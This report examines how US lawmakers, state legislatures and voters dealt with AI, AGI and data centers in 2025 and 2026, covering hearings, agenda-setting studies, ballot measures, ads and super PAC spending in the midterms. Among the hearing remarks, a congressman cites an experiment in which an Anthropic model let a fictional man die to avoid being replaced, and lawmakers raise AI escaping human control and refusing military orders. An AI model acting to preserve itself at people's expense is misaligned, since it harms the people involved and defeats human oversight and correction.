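The House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party discussed AGI at a hearing on June 25, 2025. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, said the lawmakers' grasp of AGI would have been unthinkable only months earlier. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by thezvi, quotes the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford calling the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history".

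Fourteen members spoke in the House Select Committee on the CCP's 100-minute hearing, according to its transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Five of them (Dunn, Torres, Raja Krishnamoorthi, Nathaniel Moran and Jill Tokuda) raised AGI, superintelligence, or AI that does its own research and development.

Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate AI that had escaped human control. He said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until it was known to be safe, and announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act. But he spent most of his question time on sales of advanced chips, the storage of American data in China, and a Chinese chatbot that had promoted anorexia. He ended with an experiment in which an Anthropic model let a fictional man die to avoid being replaced.

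Torres moved from superintelligence to clean energy tax credits and then to export controls. Moran asked about self-improving AI and what "red line" China must not be allowed to cross. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, answered that the danger would start once an AGI-level system could build its own successors. He did not limit this danger to China, and had earlier suggested that the United States and China might need a narrow dialogue about it.

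Tokuda asked perhaps the most direct question about AGI: whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of an advanced system and leave the whole world to deal with it. She had already used most of her five minutes on budget cuts at two federal agencies and on whether AI companies should help pay for infrastructure, so she ran out of time and had to request written answers.

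The other members' questions indicate which issues compete with AGI for lawmakers' attention. They asked about chip smuggling, the location of data centers, autonomous weapons, skilled immigration, workers in Ohio, unemployment among young graduates, and a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. Unlike AGI, that proposal was on the decision agenda in Kingdon's sense, because it was due for a vote within days.

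This committee exists to study competition with China, so we would expect it to talk about China. It also cannot send bills to the House floor. The hearing is better evidence of how AGI comes up than of how often Congress as a whole discusses it. But if this was the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had held, the typical AI hearing presumably included much less about AGI.

On April 16, 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Anthropic had recently announced its Mythos model and limited access to it because of its hacking abilities, which alarmed many members. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report posted by Rep. Dave Min's office, describes members taking turns voicing their anxieties.

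One lawmaker worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and another asked whether it should be illegal for AI to make pornographic images of real people. A third feared that a model might refuse, on moral grounds, to let American forces use lethal action. Yassamin Ansari raised AI's energy use and its role in the war with Iran. Eric Burlison, who is on the list of 21, compared AI in factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies.

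Then Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican who is not on the list, asked whether the AI race meant that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, said he did not think AI was going to kill us, but he said the government should seriously fund safety research. None of the remarks in the report mentions AGI by name. A lawmaker can worry about the most extreme risk without using the term, as Crane did, so a search for "AGI" would undercount the concern.

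Even AI as a whole got little attention that day, while members elsewhere in Congress debated government surveillance powers, the Iran war, and funding for the Department of Homeland Security.

### What state legislatures turn into law

States have passed far more AI laws than Congress. Stanford HAI counts 25 federal laws related to AI from 2016 to 2025, and 150 state laws in 2025 alone. Other trackers have similar state totals for 2025. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from the tracking service MultiState, reports 144 laws out of 1,208 bills, up from 99 out of 634 the year before. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counts 159.

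The differences come partly from what each tracker counts as an AI law. Stanford HAI includes only laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", so it misses laws that regulate "automated decisions" without using that phrase and counts laws that mention AI only in passing.

Nearly every state with a legislative session in 2026 introduced legislation to regulate AI, according to CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies that opposes many of these bills. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports from the NYU center's count that 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, along with 28 laws on data centers. At the same point in 2025, 39 states had enacted 121 AI laws, along with 27 on data centers. Fewer states had therefore passed AI laws by mid-2026, although some, including California, had not finished their sessions.

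Companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner, drew the most legislative activity in 2026. Legislators introduced more than 100 bills on them and enacted 14, eight in states fully controlled by Republicans and six in states fully controlled by Democrats. Several other laws restricted how health insurers use AI, or how sellers use it to vary prices by customer or over time.

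State lawmakers' choice of AI subjects may reflect federal pressure as well as their own interests. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 threatened lawsuits over some state AI laws but exempted child safety and data centers. Brennen thinks the exemptions may have pushed legislatures toward those subjects, but that both would probably have received plenty of attention anyway.

*Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) counts about 473 bills on data centers in the 2026 state legislative sessions, some of which began in early 2025. By the end of July, 47 had become law or passed as resolutions. This total is higher than the NYU center's 28 mainly because it covers a longer period and includes resolutions. Sixteen of the 47 imposed new regulations on data centers, and nine cut back existing incentives. Eleven percent of the bills offered new or larger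 incentives, down from 32 percent in Bernard's review a year earlier.

Bernard tracks these bills for an environmental justice group that takes a side in the dispute, but the change in direction is too large to be a matter of interpretation. Congress had 43 data center bills of its own and had passed none.

Very little of this legislation concerns the AI models that data centers run. Many activists oppose data centers because they dislike AI, but Bernard finds that objection almost entirely absent from the state bills, which deal with electricity rates, water, zoning and taxes. Only a handful of states, chiefly California, New York and Illinois, have laws aimed at frontier models.

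## Do politicians follow public attention to AI, or lead it?

Politicians probably both follow and lead public attention to AI. On other issues, members of Congress tend to follow their own party's supporters more than the general public. The most direct study of AI found that members tweeted more about it in weeks when the public did too, but its weekly data cannot show who moved first. It found no such link for tweets about competition with China, which suggests that members' interest in that topic came from somewhere other than the public.

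### Why matching agendas do not show who moved first

Voters and politicians both pay more attention to AI than they did a few years ago. Chueri and Törnberg, for example, found that the share of parliamentary speeches about AI has risen. This could be because politicians are responding to voters, because voters are picking up the subject from politicians, or because both noticed ChatGPT at the same time.

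Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Who Leads?* why older research could not tell whether politicians follow public attention or lead it. Most of it used monthly polls, typically Gallup's question about the most important problem, and broad categories such as "the economy". If voters take up an issue on the 3rd of the month and Congress takes it up on the 6th, the monthly figures show only that both rose together.

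Politicians and the public both tweet, and tweets are timestamped, so researchers can compare when each group pays attention to an issue. A common tool is a vector autoregression (VAR), a model in which each group's attention today depends on its own recent attention and that of every other group. Suppose we predict how much Congress will tweet about an issue today from how much it tweeted about that issue last week. If adding the public's tweets from last week improves the prediction, public attention leads congressional attention in a statistical sense. The same test works in the other direction, and each group can lead the other.

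One group can lead another in this sense without influencing it. If a large company announces on Monday that it is replacing 10,000 workers with AI, ordinary users might tweet about it that evening and members of Congress on Wednesday, once their staff have drafted something. The public would lead by two days, even if every member would have tweeted the same thing without hearing from any users.

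Anticipation causes a similar problem. If a committee schedules an AI hearing for Thursday and activists tweet about it on Tuesday, the public's tweets come before the hearing even though Congress prompted them. Researchers can account for some outside causes by adding news coverage to the model, but they cannot account for all of them.

### A test on tweets about AI

Schiff applied these methods to AI in the 2024 study that identified the growth, ethics and competition frames. The study uses the 1,477 congressional tweets from 2017 to 2019, 4,895,518 public tweets with the hashtag #AI, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence". Members of Congress sent about 1.1 million tweets in those years, and fewer than half of the members who tweeted mentioned AI.

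Schiff sorted the messages by keyword. Words such as "economy", "startup" and "productivity" indicated the growth frame, which Schiff calls the innovation frame. "Privacy", "bias" and "safe" indicated the ethics frame, and "China", "arms race" and "military" indicated the competition frame. A message could use several frames or none. Schiff also classified 1,000 public and 1,000 congressional messages by hand, and the keyword classifications matched these fairly well.

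| Share of AI messages using each frame | Public tweets | Congressional tweets | *New York Times* articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 19% | 28% | 90% |
| Ethics | 5% | 28% | 68% |
| Competition | 4% | 13% | 69% |

The newspaper's percentages are high largely because articles are long and a single keyword was enough to count an article. The difference between the public and Congress is more informative. Members of Congress were more than five times as likely as these members of the public to bring up ethics.

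Schiff then compared weekly totals. A standard deviation is a measure of how much a number typically varies. When public tweets about AI rose by one standard deviation, Congress sent 1.49 more AI tweets that week, on a base of 6.66. That is an increase of 22.4 percent, from about seven tweets to about eight, and a link that strong would rarely appear by chance. (The base is puzzling, because 1,477 tweets over 156 weeks works out to about 9.5 a week. On that base, the increase would be about 16 percent.)

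In the other direction, a one-standard-deviation rise in congressional tweets was associated with 753 more public tweets, a 2.4 percent increase on a base of 31,322. Schiff treats the gap between 22.4 and 2.4 percent as a sign that influence runs mainly from the public to Congress.

This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the percentages could differ this much whichever group started tweeting more first. Both percentages reflect the two groups' tendency to tweet more about AI in the same weeks. Congress tweets about AI so rarely that one or two extra tweets are a large percentage increase, while several hundred extra tweets barely change the public's total.

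Evidence of who tweeted first would be better, but Schiff's results on timing are mixed. When Schiff used public tweets from one, two or three weeks earlier to predict congressional tweets, the link was weaker and no longer statistically significant. The clearest link is therefore within a single week, and weekly totals cannot show whether the public or Congress tweeted first.

Schiff also ran a VAR model that included the newspaper. The public accounted for 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI and the newspaper for 4 to 5 percent, while Congress had almost no effect on the public. These estimates support the view that the public leads, but they do not settle the question, because such estimates generally depend on an assumption about which group influenced the other when both move in the same week. Schiff also cautions that both groups may have been reacting to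 something outside the data.

### Growth, ethics and competition with China

The link between public and congressional tweets depended on the frame. For the growth frame, a one-standard-deviation rise in public tweets was associated with 0.46 more congressional tweets, a 20 percent increase. The increases for the ethics frame (13 percent) and the competition frame (4 percent) were not statistically significant.

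Schiff did not detect a congressional response to the public's ethical concerns, but Congress may still have responded. Congress sent only about two tweets a week that used the ethics frame, so a study of this size could miss a real link of 13 percent.

Schiff put "unemployment" and words for displacement in the ethics list, so a tweet from someone afraid of losing work to AI would usually count as ethics. The growth result therefore mostly reflects people discussing AI as a business opportunity, and is not evidence that Congress responded to fear of job losses.

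Public tweets about competition did almost nothing to predict congressional ones, even though the competition frame's share of congressional AI tweets rose from about 0 percent in 2017 to about 25 percent by the end of 2019. The frame's keywords also cover Russia, weapons and war, so some of these tweets may not have been about China. Users of #AI probably did not persuade members of Congress to describe AI as a contest.

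Schiff suggests that members of Congress were listening to military and foreign policy experts. This is plausible and fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics. But Schiff did not measure what experts, officials or lobbyists were telling Congress, so their influence is a guess based on the public's apparent lack of influence.

Congress's attention to AI ethics rose even faster, from almost nothing to about half of its AI tweets, while the public's grew only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. If experts and insiders drove both trends, some of them wanted Congress to worry about China, while others wanted it to worry about bias and privacy. Schiff (2022) drew on several kinds of evidence in the dissertation *Setting the Agenda for AI* and concluded that the American AI agenda "remains primarily expert-driven".

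*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) describes these insiders in more detail at the state level, using a survey of 129 state legislators and a study of AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022. Promoters of early AI bills included industries that AI was disrupting, and they relied on academics whom both parties found credible. They also tried to attach AI to an existing policy area where the parties were not already fighting. Since then, lobbying has become more coordinated and disagreements between the parties have grown.

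Officials sometimes ask the public directly. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared how the United States, Australia and Colombia invited comments on AI policy. The American consultation had 52 highly technical sub-questions and drew 326 submissions, according to George Washington University's summary of the research, *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025). An ordinary person worried about AI would have had trouble answering those questions. Most submissions across the three countries came from academics, companies and policy insiders, and the American consultation led to no clear change in policy.

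### Whom Congress follows on other issues

Barberá and colleagues have stronger evidence on whether politicians or the public turn to an issue first, although none of it concerns AI. They analyzed 46 political issues, including gun violence, the minimum wage and government surveillance, in about 650,000 tweets by members of Congress and about 45 million by samples of the public, all from 2013 and 2014.

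The study distinguished four groups of the public. It represented the general public with a random sample of about 25,000 American users, and the attentive public with 10,000 users who followed at least one of five major news organizations. It represented each party's supporters with 10,000 users who followed at least three members of Congress from that party and none from the other.

Barberá and colleagues used daily data, so their VAR model could detect a lead of a day or two that would disappear in Schiff's weekly totals. The model also included tweets from 36 large news organizations. The table shows what it predicts if a group that had been ignoring an issue gives it 10 percent of its attention for one day. Each figure is the extra attention a party in Congress then gives the issue, in percentage points, added up over the next 15 days.

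| Group that takes up the issue | Democrats in Congress | Republicans in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Their own party's supporters | about 3 | about 3 |
| The other party's supporters | 2.5 | 2 |
| Attentive public | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| General public | 2 | 1.5 |

Members respond most to their own supporters and least to the general public. The gap in the table is not enormous, but the general public rarely gives any political issue as much as a tenth of its attention, so it seldom gets even the response shown there. Members were slightly more responsive to the general public in 2014, an election year, than in 2013.

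Members of Congress also influenced Republican supporters, who gave the issue an extra 0.75 to 1.25 points of attention after the same change in attention by Congress. This was much less than Congress gave in response to them. But politicians devote far more of their tweets to politics than anyone else does, so they make large changes in attention more often. They could therefore still have a lot of influence, even if supporters respond only a little to each change.

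These results help explain why Schiff found that the public may lead Congress on AI, even though Barberá and colleagues found little sign that the general public leads it on any issue. Schiff's "public" was people who cared enough about AI to use the hashtag, so they were more like an attentive public. Schiff also found that the link was much stronger, per member, for the 42 members who had tweeted about AI at least ten times. Much of what the study measured may have been a conversation between people who were already interested in AI.

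Findings about whose views matter can also depend on which data researchers choose. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) reexamined a famous claim that American policy hardly reflects what low- and middle-income people want. Researchers had looked only at policies on which income groups disagreed, and a pattern in part of the data can differ from the pattern in all of it. The criticism doesn't apply directly to Barberá and colleagues, who studied attention instead of policy and did not restrict their data in this way, but it is still a reason to be cautious about any single model of political influence.

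### An experiment with state legislators

An experiment can make it much easier to tell what caused what. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislative offices, sending each office one of six messages chosen at random. Because the choice was random, differences in how the offices responded can be attributed to the messages.

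Some offices received expert information about AI, with a fact sheet. Others received a story, such as one about growing competition between the United States and China or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. A control group received only basic information about the think tank. Schiff and Schiff measured whether anyone in each office clicked on the material, or registered for or attended an AI webinar.

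Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, report that expert information raised engagement by 28 percent compared with the control message, and stories raised it by 34 percent. They consider the two equally effective. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices in the control group had engaged, the number would have been 128 with expert information and 134 with stories.

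Legislators' offices engaged with messages about ethics and society as much as with those about economics and competition, regardless of the legislator's party. This suggests that a lack of interest in ethics does not explain Congress's weak response to public tweets about it. Offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to engage, perhaps because they had more to learn.

The experiment shows that an organized group can get some attention from legislators with a single email, but not that the attention lasted or changed a bill. It tested a think tank's message rather than pressure from voters, which might have had a larger effect or none.

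### What has changed since ChatGPT

Schiff's data end almost three years before the release of ChatGPT. At that time, few people had knowingly used an AI chatbot, and data centers were not a major political issue. Twitter users who post about AI also tend to be younger, more educated, more urban and more often male than Americans in general. Only 5 percent of their tweets used the ethics frame, whereas most Americans in 2026 polls are worried about privacy, jobs and children's safety. Schiff's results are therefore little evidence of whether Congress would follow these worried voters.

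No one appears to have published a repeat of Schiff's test with data from after ChatGPT's release. *Who sets the AI Agenda?*, a study listed on the program of an April 2026 conference, compares how presidents and Congress discuss AI, but its data are speeches and congressional records, which do not measure public attention.

The closest recent research is about state politics in general. *Bottom Up?* (2026), by Andreu Casas and colleagues, analyzed more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021 and found that state legislators follow both members of Congress and the public in their own states. Within the public, committed partisans who follow state politics closely had the most influence, according to *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary by CSMaP, the New York University center behind the study. Local news organizations had a moderate influence, while presidents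 and national news organizations had no substantial effect. If the same is true of AI, state legislators could start discussing it because members of Congress do, even without a change in public opinion.

Party leaders may also be shaping public opinion of AI. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024. By May 2026, Republicans had become more favorable, while favorable opinion among Democrats had almost disappeared. The change came as the Trump administration promoted AI and reversed earlier federal oversight, so voters may have been following politicians' positions. Democrats could also have been reacting to the companies' own behavior, and two polls cannot distinguish these explanations.

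Opinions on AI regulation have not fully split along party lines. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, 24 percent said she would have done about the same on AI regulation, the highest share for any issue in the survey. The figure was 22 percent among both Democrats and Republicans. Members of Congress respond most to their own party's supporters, so they may pay more attention to AI if those supporters come to see it as a party issue. Agreement between the parties would then be harder to reach.

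## Which signs of public pressure make politicians act?

Politicians seem to act most readily when a sign of public pressure takes effort or sacrifice to send and threatens their own seats. In 2026, opposition to data centers produced almost every such sign, and candidates in both parties took harder positions before anyone had voted. It is much less clear that voters in the November 3 midterms punished incumbents for supporting AI.

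### Cheap signals and costly ones

A signal that takes more effort to send is more informative because people who care little are less likely to send it. In the invented district described earlier, 700 voters favor safety tests for AI models, and 7 would change their vote over the issue. A poll finds the 700, and many of them may also sign an online petition that takes ten seconds. A four-hour hearing on a weeknight mostly attracts people like the 7, whom a politician most needs to know about.

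The table puts eight signals in rough order, starting with the cheapest and least threatening.

| Signal | Cost to the people sending it | What it threatens | What an official still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll answer | A few minutes | Nothing directly | Whether anyone will vote on the issue |
| Petition | A signature | Little, though organizers now have a list of names | Whether the signers will do anything else |
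| Protest or packed hearing | An evening or more | Bad publicity and determined opponents | How many people who stayed home agree |
| Donation | Money | A better-funded opponent | Whether the donor's view is popular |
| Campaign ad | Up to millions of dollars | The official's reputation | Whether the ad changes votes |
| Local moratorium | Months of organizing | A project the official may want | Whether people object to AI or to a building |
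| Ballot measure | A campaign that must win a majority | The official's control of the decision | What voters elsewhere think |
| Lost seat | The voter's only vote for that office | The official's career | Which issue was responsible |

This order is debatable. An evening's wages may matter more to a nurse than $25 million does to a billionaire, and a ballot measure takes organizers months of work but each voter only a few seconds. Votes for Congress are the most threatening signal to politicians, but also the hardest to interpret. Unlike a vote on a ballot measure, which concerns a single question, a vote for Congress combines a person's opinions on prices, the president, the candidates and much else, so defeated incumbents know that voters wanted someone different but not why.

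### Protests and local moratoriums

Thousands of Americans went to local government buildings in 2026 to testify against data centers. *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (Arria, 2026) reports that more than 500 jurisdictions had banned data centers, at least temporarily, before the midterms. That is a little over 1 percent of the roughly 39,000 counties, cities and townships in the United States, but most of the others probably had no data center to reject.

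Unlike a protest, a moratorium on data centers needs local politicians' approval. A mayor who sees one pass in the next town learns that officials with similar voters thought it politically safer to block data centers than to welcome them. But a moratorium can also be an easy gesture, because a council that has received no applications gives up very little by refusing them for a year.

These disputes can also affect more powerful politicians. In May, demonstrators protested at the Utah State Capitol against a data center called Stratos in Box Elder County. The Utah broadcaster KSL, in a link accompanying *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), says that a controversial proposal in that county helped unseat the president of the state Senate and two county commissioners. Even if other factors contributed, other legislators are likely to notice a Senate president's defeat.

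### Campaign ads

Ads are evidence of what campaigns believe will move voters, because campaigns usually test a message before spending heavily on it. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads about technology companies in 136 races: 100 for the House, 17 for the Senate and 19 for governor. Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wants Democrats to be tougher on the technology industry, so it had a reason to look for many such races.

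Its staff searched the captions of television and radio broadcasts from July 1 to October 30, along with the political ad libraries of Google and Meta. They probably missed some ads, because the broadcast service did not cover every station or any streaming television. Their definition was also broad, with listed search terms that included "big tech", "surveillance", "kids online" and "data center", but not "artificial intelligence". The figure of 136 races is therefore not a count of races about AI, let alone AGI.

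The group found such ads from 153 campaigns (125 Democratic and 28 Republican) in 136 races, so both sides ran them in at least 17 races. In August, Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) had already noted that candidates in both parties were increasingly accusing opponents of ignoring local concerns about data centers.

Estimates of spending on political ads about data centers and AI vary widely. According to an Associated Press story carried by KSL, the ad tracker AdImpact counted more than $380 million for television ads that mentioned data centers, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one. That implies at least $285 million from Democrats. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) puts Democratic-aligned spending on ads against data centers at $140 million, and Tech Oversight gives about $60 million for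 ads on AI and tech accountability. The trackers presumably differ in what they count. For example, a tracker can include the full cost of an ad with 25 seconds on grocery prices and 5 on data centers, or leave the ad out.

Some evidence suggests the ads did not work very well. According to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), campaign operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* that messages against data centers were performing poorly. After the vote, an analysis circulating online found that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not.

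That comparison may make the ads look less effective than they were. Tech Oversight found its broader category of ads in 86 percent of the Senate races rated as toss-ups and in every toss-up race for governor. If campaigns used data center ads mainly in close races, the candidates who ran them would do worse on average than Democrats in safe seats, even if every ad helped. Reason magazine suggests another explanation, that the ads gave Democrats little advantage because Republicans had also turned against data centers.

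There is better evidence that the campaign changed what candidates promised. David Crowley, the Democratic candidate for governor of Wisconsin, at first opposed any moratorium on data centers. After his Republican opponent pressed him to take a harder line, he backed a moratorium and an end to a sales tax exemption for data centers. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, who lost, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who won, also became more skeptical as the election approached, according to Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser. Mamo thought they were reacting to public resistance, but he had not seen their internal polls (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

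### The 41 ballot measures

Opponents of data centers won 40 of the 41 local votes held on November 3. News reports often describe this as voters approving 40 of 41 limits on data centers, but Mills gives a more precise breakdown. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement for data centers and other developments. (Reason counts two exceptions, and reports also disagree about whether the measures were in 10 states or 13.)

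Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while five other Ohio communities banned all data centers. All seven votes in Illinois went against development, although some were only advisory. Many margins were large. In Edgewater, Florida, for example, 77 percent of voters approved a ban.

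These results are the clearest evidence of public opinion in the campaign, because each voter answered a single question that had consequences for their town, at least where the measure was binding. They also show that the opposition comes from both parties. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said Democratic and Republican areas differed little in how they voted on the measures.

But the 41 places are not a representative sample of the country. A measure typically reaches the ballot because local people have organized, often against a particular project, so the list leaves out towns that were content with their data centers. The results are also weak evidence of what voters want done about AI models. Persily thinks that general anxiety about AI influenced how people saw the buildings, and the pollster Brent Buchanan heard some focus group participants wonder whether data centers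 would expand surveillance. Others just called them "soulless" places where nobody works.

A ballot measure may take some pressure off a member of Congress. Voters can ban a data center and reelect the representative who welcomed it on the same ballot, so those who care most about stopping it no longer have to vote for the other party.

### Did support for AI cost incumbents their seats?

Newsweek concluded that the members of Congress most in favor of AI were the most likely to lose. Its AI Policy Scorecard used votes and public statements to rate every member from 1 ("AI Skeptic") to 5 ("AI Booster"). Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time Newsweek published, the morning after the election, 13 were boosters.

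The number does not support that conclusion. It is the share of losers who were boosters, but the claim depends on how often boosters lost compared with other Republicans. Calculating that requires the share of boosters among the Republicans who *kept* their seats, which Newsweek's article does not give.

A hypothetical example shows how much the missing figure matters. Suppose 200 House Republicans ran for reelection and 15 lost, including 13 boosters.

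| Boosters among the 185 winners | Share of all boosters who lost | Share of all others who lost |
|---|---|---|
| 161 (87%) | 13 of 174 (7.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| 137 (74%) | 13 of 150 (8.7%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| 87 (47%) | 13 of 100 (13%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |

Newsweek's 13 of 15 is compatible with both the first row, where support for AI made no difference, and the last, where boosters were more than six times as likely to lose. Even in the middle row, where boosters lost about twice as often, the difference could easily be luck. If we picked 15 of those 200 Republicans at random, we would get 13 or more boosters about one time in four.

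Many of the surviving Republicans may have been boosters too. On data centers, Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on the scorecard, which Newsweek labels "Lean Booster", and Democrats averaged 1.97. The averages don't show how many members were above the line, and data centers were only one of five categories. The two parties' averages were close on the other four. But NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* placed 256 members by their public comments and described the results as strikingly partisan. If most Republicans favor AI, so will most of the Republicans who lose in any bad year for the party, just as most of them will favor lower taxes.

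The year was very bad for Republicans, who lost both the House and the Senate under an unpopular president. Several of the 13 defeated boosters, including Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania and Thomas Kean Jr. of New Jersey, represented districts that Democrats had tried to win for years. A fair test would compare boosters with other Republicans in equally competitive districts. It would also need the final results, because some races were still undecided when Newsweek published. Its list of 13 omits Bill Huizenga of Michigan, who also lost.

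Newsweek gives the wrong percentage for the Senate. It says that two of the five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two of five is 40 percent. The 60 percent seems to include a third senator, Darlene Graham of South Carolina, whom the article mentions because of the industry money behind her campaign, not because of her score. Five senators are too few for either percentage to tell us much.

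Graham's defeat is still the best example for Newsweek's view. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, ran ads calling her "Data Center Darline" and won a seat that few expected Democrats to win. But the ads also presented Graham as a puppet of the president who cared more about his data center than about living costs, so they could have appealed to voters who disliked Trump, high prices or data centers.

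**Races for governor.** Democrats took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa, several of which have many data centers. According to Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security consultancy, 32 of the 34 candidates who had won races for governor by November 5 supported restricting data centers or regulating them more strongly, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. These numbers are a good guide to what the new governors may do, but they can't establish that the position won votes, because they leave out the losing candidates. Nearly all of the losers may also have wanted stronger rules, since both parties moved in that direction during the campaign.

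### What voters told pollsters

Data centers were an issue in several states in the November 2025 elections, but Fortune (2025) noted afterward that no exit poll could show whether people had considered them when voting. The 2026 exit polls included questions about this, and voters' answers again depended on the question asked.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial one. A majority in NBC's exit poll also called them crucial or a major factor, but this is probably the same finding, since the networks usually share an exit poll. Few voters chose data centers or AI when they had to single out one issue. In an NBC poll in October, 3 percent named data centers as the country's most important issue. The Republican polling firm Cygnal found after the election that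 AI had driven 1 percent of votes, the lowest share of any option it offered.

Both results can be true. A voter can name six major factors, many of which would have led to the same vote. The low figures may also leave out anger about data centers that voters reported as concern about the cost of living, as Reason points out.

Opponents of data centers mostly voted for Democrats, according to CBS News. Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centers, so the issue may not explain those votes. Most self-identified Republicans also opposed having a new data center in their area, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. For these voters, at least, the issue rarely outweighed party loyalty.

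An exit poll by Hart Research for the environmental group Climate Power was more favorable to Democrats. It found that they had a 21-point advantage over Republicans on data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). But voters in NBC's exit polls preferred Democrats on every issue except immigration, according to Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all* (2026). The 21-point lead may therefore mostly reflect Democrats' general popularity, and we could only tell by comparing it with their lead on other issues among the same voters.

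No study published by early December appears to have separated the effect of AI from those of prices, corruption and presidential approval. A study could compare districts that voted alike in 2024, some near a proposed data center and others not, to see whether Republicans lost more ground in the districts near one. An experiment could ask voters to choose between two invented candidates who differ on data centers and several other issues. Until then, the most reasonable guess is that data centers helped Democrats a little in some places, and that most of the defeated Republicans would have lost anyway.

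### Industry money

Technology companies and investors were applying pressure in the other direction, mainly through super PACs, political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

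The money came from two rival networks, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future, the larger network, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, July 2026) describes the purpose of Leading the Future's spending as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who promote them.

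The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier models. Public First spent nearly twice as much, about $15 million, supporting him. Bores came second. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten its main target, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

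The general election went worse for Leading the Future. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Graham's race in South Carolina, the most the industry spent on any competitive general election race. Most of its other general election money went to safe seats. The group had launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million.

*Fortune*'s tally of the closest races found that most Republicans backed by either network lost, including those supported by the side that wants regulation. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but they don't by themselves show that voters rejected AI money. As with Newsweek's boosters, the problem is the comparison, because Republicans in close races mostly lost that year, whoever paid for their ads.

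Super PACs' own success rates are no better as evidence, because a group can raise its rate by giving small sums to candidates who would win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examined Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that announced a win rate of about 92 percent. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. About half of its $154.5 million went to help losing candidates.

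The win rate matters because much of the money's power comes from fear. If a state legislator sees $8 million spent against Bores and quietly drops a bill, the super PAC has achieved its aim without influencing an election, and no tally of wins and losses would include that success. White argues that lawmakers' fear of the cryptocurrency groups gave them much of their influence in Congress, and that the groups' defeats have weakened it. The same is probably true of the AI groups, though $20 million still buys a lot of ads in a state legislative primary.

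The industry noticed the change in mood before the election. At the end of October, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### How officials responded

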